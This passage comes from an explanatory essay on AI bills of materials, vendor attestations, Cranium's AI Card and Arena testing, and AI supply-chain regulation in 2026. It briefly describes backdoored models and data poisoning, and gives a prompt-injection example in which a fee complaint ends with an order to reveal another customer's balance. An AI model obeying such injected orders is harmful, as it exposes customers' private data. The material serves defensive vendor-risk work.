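If researchers discover a year later that the uploader planted a backdoor, the bank can search its vendors' AI BOMs and find the affected tool the same day. The vendor's own training changed the weights, so the hash of the model in use would not match the bad file. The bank would find the tool only because the vendor also recorded the original download. Friedman and Leiserson warn that a model's origins are hard to document in precise detail when someone has retrained it extensively or merged several models.

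Others besides Dambrot want customers to ask for these lists. In 2023 the Global Resilience Federation, a group that helps companies share security information, convened a working group on AI security and asked KPMG to write up its discussions. The resulting guide, KPMG's *Balancing ROI and Risk* (2023), advises companies to require a bill of materials from third parties so that they can track risks. Dambrot and three Cranium colleagues are among dozens of named contributors, so the advice is the group's, not his alone. KPMG and Cranium both had something to sell, but the contributors from Wells Fargo and Johnson & Johnson worked for companies that would be buyers.

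The guide's chapter on AI BOMs says the group wanted them because its members found it hard to tell where their own organisations used AI, and because ordinary vendor assessments gave suppliers no consistent way to disclose AI use. The chapter tells companies to ask what a supplier's AI is built from, even when the source code is private, and whether one organisation trained a model before another trained it further, as happened with the bank's tool. But it offers no format for an AI BOM, and its main advice for getting the information is to add questions to the vendor questionnaire.

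### The AI Card

According to Cranium's *Adopt and accelerate AI safety*, the AI Card holds an AI BOM, a report on the system's vulnerabilities, and attestations that the system complies with chosen rules. Those rules can be a customer's own standards, the EU's AI Act, or the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. When the card launched, SiliconANGLE reported that customers could set different security benchmarks for each vendor.

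A vendor can give the same card to many customers instead of filling in a new form for each, which saves work much as Prevalent's shared database of assessments did. Another Cranium case study describes a global life sciences company that uses the platform to share its own cards and request them from vendors.

A customer should trust some parts of the card more than others. The parts list and the vulnerability report are based on a scan or a test, but an attestation is only the vendor's word. Cranium's *Securing the AI Revolution* (2024) blurs this difference. It describes a financial firm using an AI Card for "certifying the security" of its AI and giving its clients a "compliance trustmark". Certification normally means that an independent party has checked, but this firm produced the card itself, with software it had chosen, to reassure its own clients.

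Cranium has since made attestations easier to produce. Its ComplianceAgent uses AI to draft answers to compliance questionnaires from a company's documents, with human oversight, according to Help Net Security's *New Cranium AI features enhance compliance, security, and agentic AI scalability*. This could help with the old problem of forms going to people who don't know the subject, but the answers are no better verified, and a company can complete a form with less thought.

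KPMG, which took a minority stake in Cranium, sells a similar product that reduces an AI system to a score. The sample in KPMG's *When trust in AI matters, system cards keep score* shows how such a score can mislead. In it, a chatbot gets 98 for security even though, according to a note, backdoor detection "was not able to be tested". The chatbot gets no score for data integrity because KPMG's testers had no access to the training data behind other companies' models.

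The chatbot's total of 88 is the average of its nine other scores, so the missing data integrity score does not lower it. Counting that score as zero would reduce the total to 79. The chatbot is only an illustration, and KPMG does print both gaps on the card. But a buyer who looks only at the total would not learn that nobody had checked the training data or looked for backdoors, which are the main worries with a model of unknown origin.

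### Attacking vendors' models on purpose

Cranium launched Arena, its adversarial testing platform, in May 2025 (Cranium, 2025). It combines automated attacks with human testers, and Dambrot said it would let companies "move beyond passive monitoring". One of the main attacks is prompt injection, giving a language model text that makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Someone testing the bank's tool might write an ordinary complaint about a fee and end it with an order to show another customer's balance.

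If the tool obeys, the bank has learned something that the vendor probably didn't know and so couldn't have put on a form. Arena lists weaknesses in order of importance, with evidence that helps engineers reproduce them. A later feature, Arena Shield, adds restrictions to the system and retests it to see whether they work.

Testing is the most direct of Dambrot's remedies because it examines what a system does instead of what its maker writes about it. Cranium's automated testing attacks a simulation built from the system's bill of materials, which keeps the attacks away from a live service. But if the bill of materials leaves out a component, or the vendor has set up the real system differently, the results may not apply to what customers use.

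Testing can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't prove that none remain. The Global Resilience Federation's guide describes four kinds of attack, and testers can try three of them by sending queries to a finished model:

- **Evasion:** altering an input slightly so that the model gets it wrong.
- **Inference:** working out private information about the training data.
- **Functional extraction:** copying the model by collecting its answers to many questions.

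The fourth, data poisoning, happens before testing starts, so testers can easily miss it. A clean result also goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model, so the customer has to pay for repeated testing.

### The 15-vendor case study

Cranium's customer case study describes all three remedies applied to suppliers. An unnamed global financial services organisation asked 15 vendors for AI BOMs. The vendors ran CodeSensor and found 54 models, 229 technologies and 57 vulnerabilities, an average of 3.8 vulnerabilities per vendor and about one per model. One user reported generating an AI BOM in 30 minutes without help.

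Each vendor then attested to its own compliance with a "starter pack" based on NIST's framework. This produced an AI Card that the vendor could share. Cranium also ran penetration tests on the vendors' models in Arena. The client worked with its vendors to write a security standard for third-party AI in financial services, and Cranium reports that the vendors welcomed the initiative.

The model count is the most interesting result. A customer that lists 15 suppliers may depend on several times as many models, which a review that treats each supplier as one item would miss. But the study doesn't give the number of models the client already knew about or the number that several vendors shared.

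The vulnerability count is much harder to interpret. The study first credits CodeSensor with finding 57 vulnerabilities, then credits Arena's penetration tests with finding 57. CodeSensor reads code and Arena attacks models, so it would be a strange coincidence if both had found exactly 57. Perhaps 57 is the combined total, but then a reader can't tell whether the expensive testing found anything that the scan missed.

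Cranium doesn't rate the severity of the 57 vulnerabilities either, so they could be anything from outdated libraries to ways of stealing customers' data. The only one it describes is in a vendor's sentiment analysis model, which judges the mood of a text. The model was open to inference attacks, "risking predictive accuracy". This is odd, because the guide that Cranium's staff contributed to treats inference attacks as a threat to privacy. Cranium recommended limiting access and the number of queries, among other fixes, but the study doesn't report whether the vendor adopted them.

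The study had no comparison group, such as similar vendors that went through an ordinary review, so it can't show that Cranium's process works better. It is also a sales document about a client that outsiders can't contact. It makes it plausible that a large financial firm can get 15 vendors to cooperate, but it offers almost no evidence that those vendors became safer.

### Objections and replies

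**A list of parts doesn't reveal a backdoor.** The bank's tool would have the same AI BOM whether its uploader was a helpful hobbyist or a criminal. Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that an AI BOM can't fully capture how a system behaves, and that these lists by themselves don't do much for a customer's security. Schleifer (2026) similarly writes in *Software Transparency Is Changing*, an introduction to a podcast with Friedman, that knowing what is inside software "is only the beginning".

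The argument for the lists is that they let customers respond quickly when someone else discovers a problem. That is a good reason to have them, but they do nothing about a backdoor that nobody has found. The lists will also be less complete for AI agents, which may connect to new tools and services while they run.

**Self-attestation repeats the weakness of questionnaires.** A vendor that writes its own AI BOM can leave things out. Friedman and Leiserson reply that a list of parts is easier to check than most promises. A buyer can see whether the list exists and follows the required format. If an undeclared component turns up later, the vendor may have plainly broken its contract, but someone has to find the component first.

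This reply doesn't work for the attestations in Cranium's case study. NIST's framework concerns how well an organisation manages its risks, and a customer can't disprove a vague claim about risk management by finding one undeclared file. Friedman and Leiserson themselves warn that self-attestation to vague requirements gives vendors too little reason to collect good data.

**Vendors may refuse to disclose.** Many of the largest commercial developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson concede that this information will often be missing for the most widely used models. Even the US Army, which considered asking contractors for AI BOMs in 2023, wanted only a simpler data sheet by 2024, according to Moyle. A mid-sized bank will probably have to settle for less than an AI BOM too.

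Foley & Lardner's *AI Bills of Materials (AI BOMs) and Model Provenance* (2026) suggests contract alternatives for when a vendor can't disclose something. The vendor could place the details in escrow with a neutral party or submit to an outside security review. Friedman and Leiserson suggest asking a narrower question. For example, a European company worried about privacy could request an outside assessment of whether the training data met its legal requirements, instead of the full list of sources. These compromises are sensible with a vendor that needs the sale, but a dominant model provider can refuse them as easily as it refuses the AI BOM. The 15 vendors in Cranium's study did cooperate, though the study doesn't report whether others declined.

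**Software bills of materials (SBOMs) have spread slowly.** In 2024 Moyle wrote that companies without a regulatory need for SBOMs probably weren't using them, despite years of pressure from governments and large buyers. Moyle expected AI BOMs might also take years, but still recommended asking for them, partly because the question makes a company look at its own AI supply chain. Regulation has since grown stronger. Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs by June 2026. The precedent suggests AI BOMs will spread when somebody requires them, and that Dambrot's urging won't be enough.

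### What would make suppliers provide AI BOMs

Friedman and Leiserson think vendors, customers and toolmakers are waiting for one another, because vendors don't know what an AI BOM must contain, customers don't know what to request, and toolmakers don't know what to build. Several companies already sell AI BOMs, but if each decides for itself what to include, a bank with 50 vendors will struggle to search or compare the results.

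To get suppliers to act, Friedman and Leiserson want developers, cloud companies, security researchers and customers to agree on a short list of required contents. A similar process produced the minimum contents of an SBOM. Without buyers waiting for the result, the talks could drag on as an academic exercise.

Buyers can start sooner by requiring in a contract that a vendor know what is in its AI product and quickly assess whether a newly discovered problem affects it. The contract need not prescribe any document. The payment card industry already has a similar rule that requires an inventory of software components but leaves the details open. The bank could put such a term in its next contract and ask the vendor about one suspicious model at a time.

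This leaves the information with the vendor, so Friedman and Leiserson see it as a first step. They oppose demanding full AI BOMs before there is agreement on the contents, because vendors would have to prepare a different version for each customer and would be more likely to resist the idea altogether. Their model legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the contents and another 180 to write the requirement into government contracts. That is about two years, which is a long time in AI but less than SBOMs took.

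### Standards and legal duties in late 2026

The technical formats mostly exist, but there is no agreement on which details to include. SPDX and CycloneDX, the two main SBOM formats, can both describe models and datasets. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published "minimum elements" for AI, 48 by Friedman and Leiserson's count. They include a model's lineage, the provenance of its data and its defences against prompt injection, and they supplement an ordinary SBOM, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

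The G7 group says its elements are not mandatory and create no standards or legislation. Friedman and Leiserson reasonably object that making the elements optional weakens them as a minimum. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently.

Ordinary software is further along. In July, the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partners from more than a dozen countries updated the recommended contents of an SBOM in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). *SBOMs Under Pressure* (Trent, 2026) reports that Europe's Cyber Resilience Act will make SBOMs a legal requirement when it applies in full on 11 December 2027. The Act's duty to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on 11 September 2026. An SBOM would cover the libraries around the bank's model, but it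 needn't reveal where the model's training data came from.

The EU's AI Act doesn't require an AI BOM, though parts of it call for similar information. European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2025 as the start of the rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. They require developers to give technical information to companies that build on their models and to publish a summary of the training content. Many open-source models are exempt from the first requirement. Most of the Act's other rules have applied since 2 August 2026, including the duty to tell people when they're dealing with a chatbot.

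The closest thing to an AI BOM is the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. It covers software components, training datasets and where the data came from. But in 2026 lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists as high-risk. For AI inside regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

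One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A vendor that uses an AI Card today to attest that its credit-scoring system meets the high-risk rules is therefore judging itself against rules that don't yet apply, with most of the standards unfinished.

The bank's customer-service tool probably wouldn't count as high-risk, since it answers questions about fees and doesn't decide who gets a loan. Even after 2028, the bank would have to negotiate for an AI BOM in its contract.
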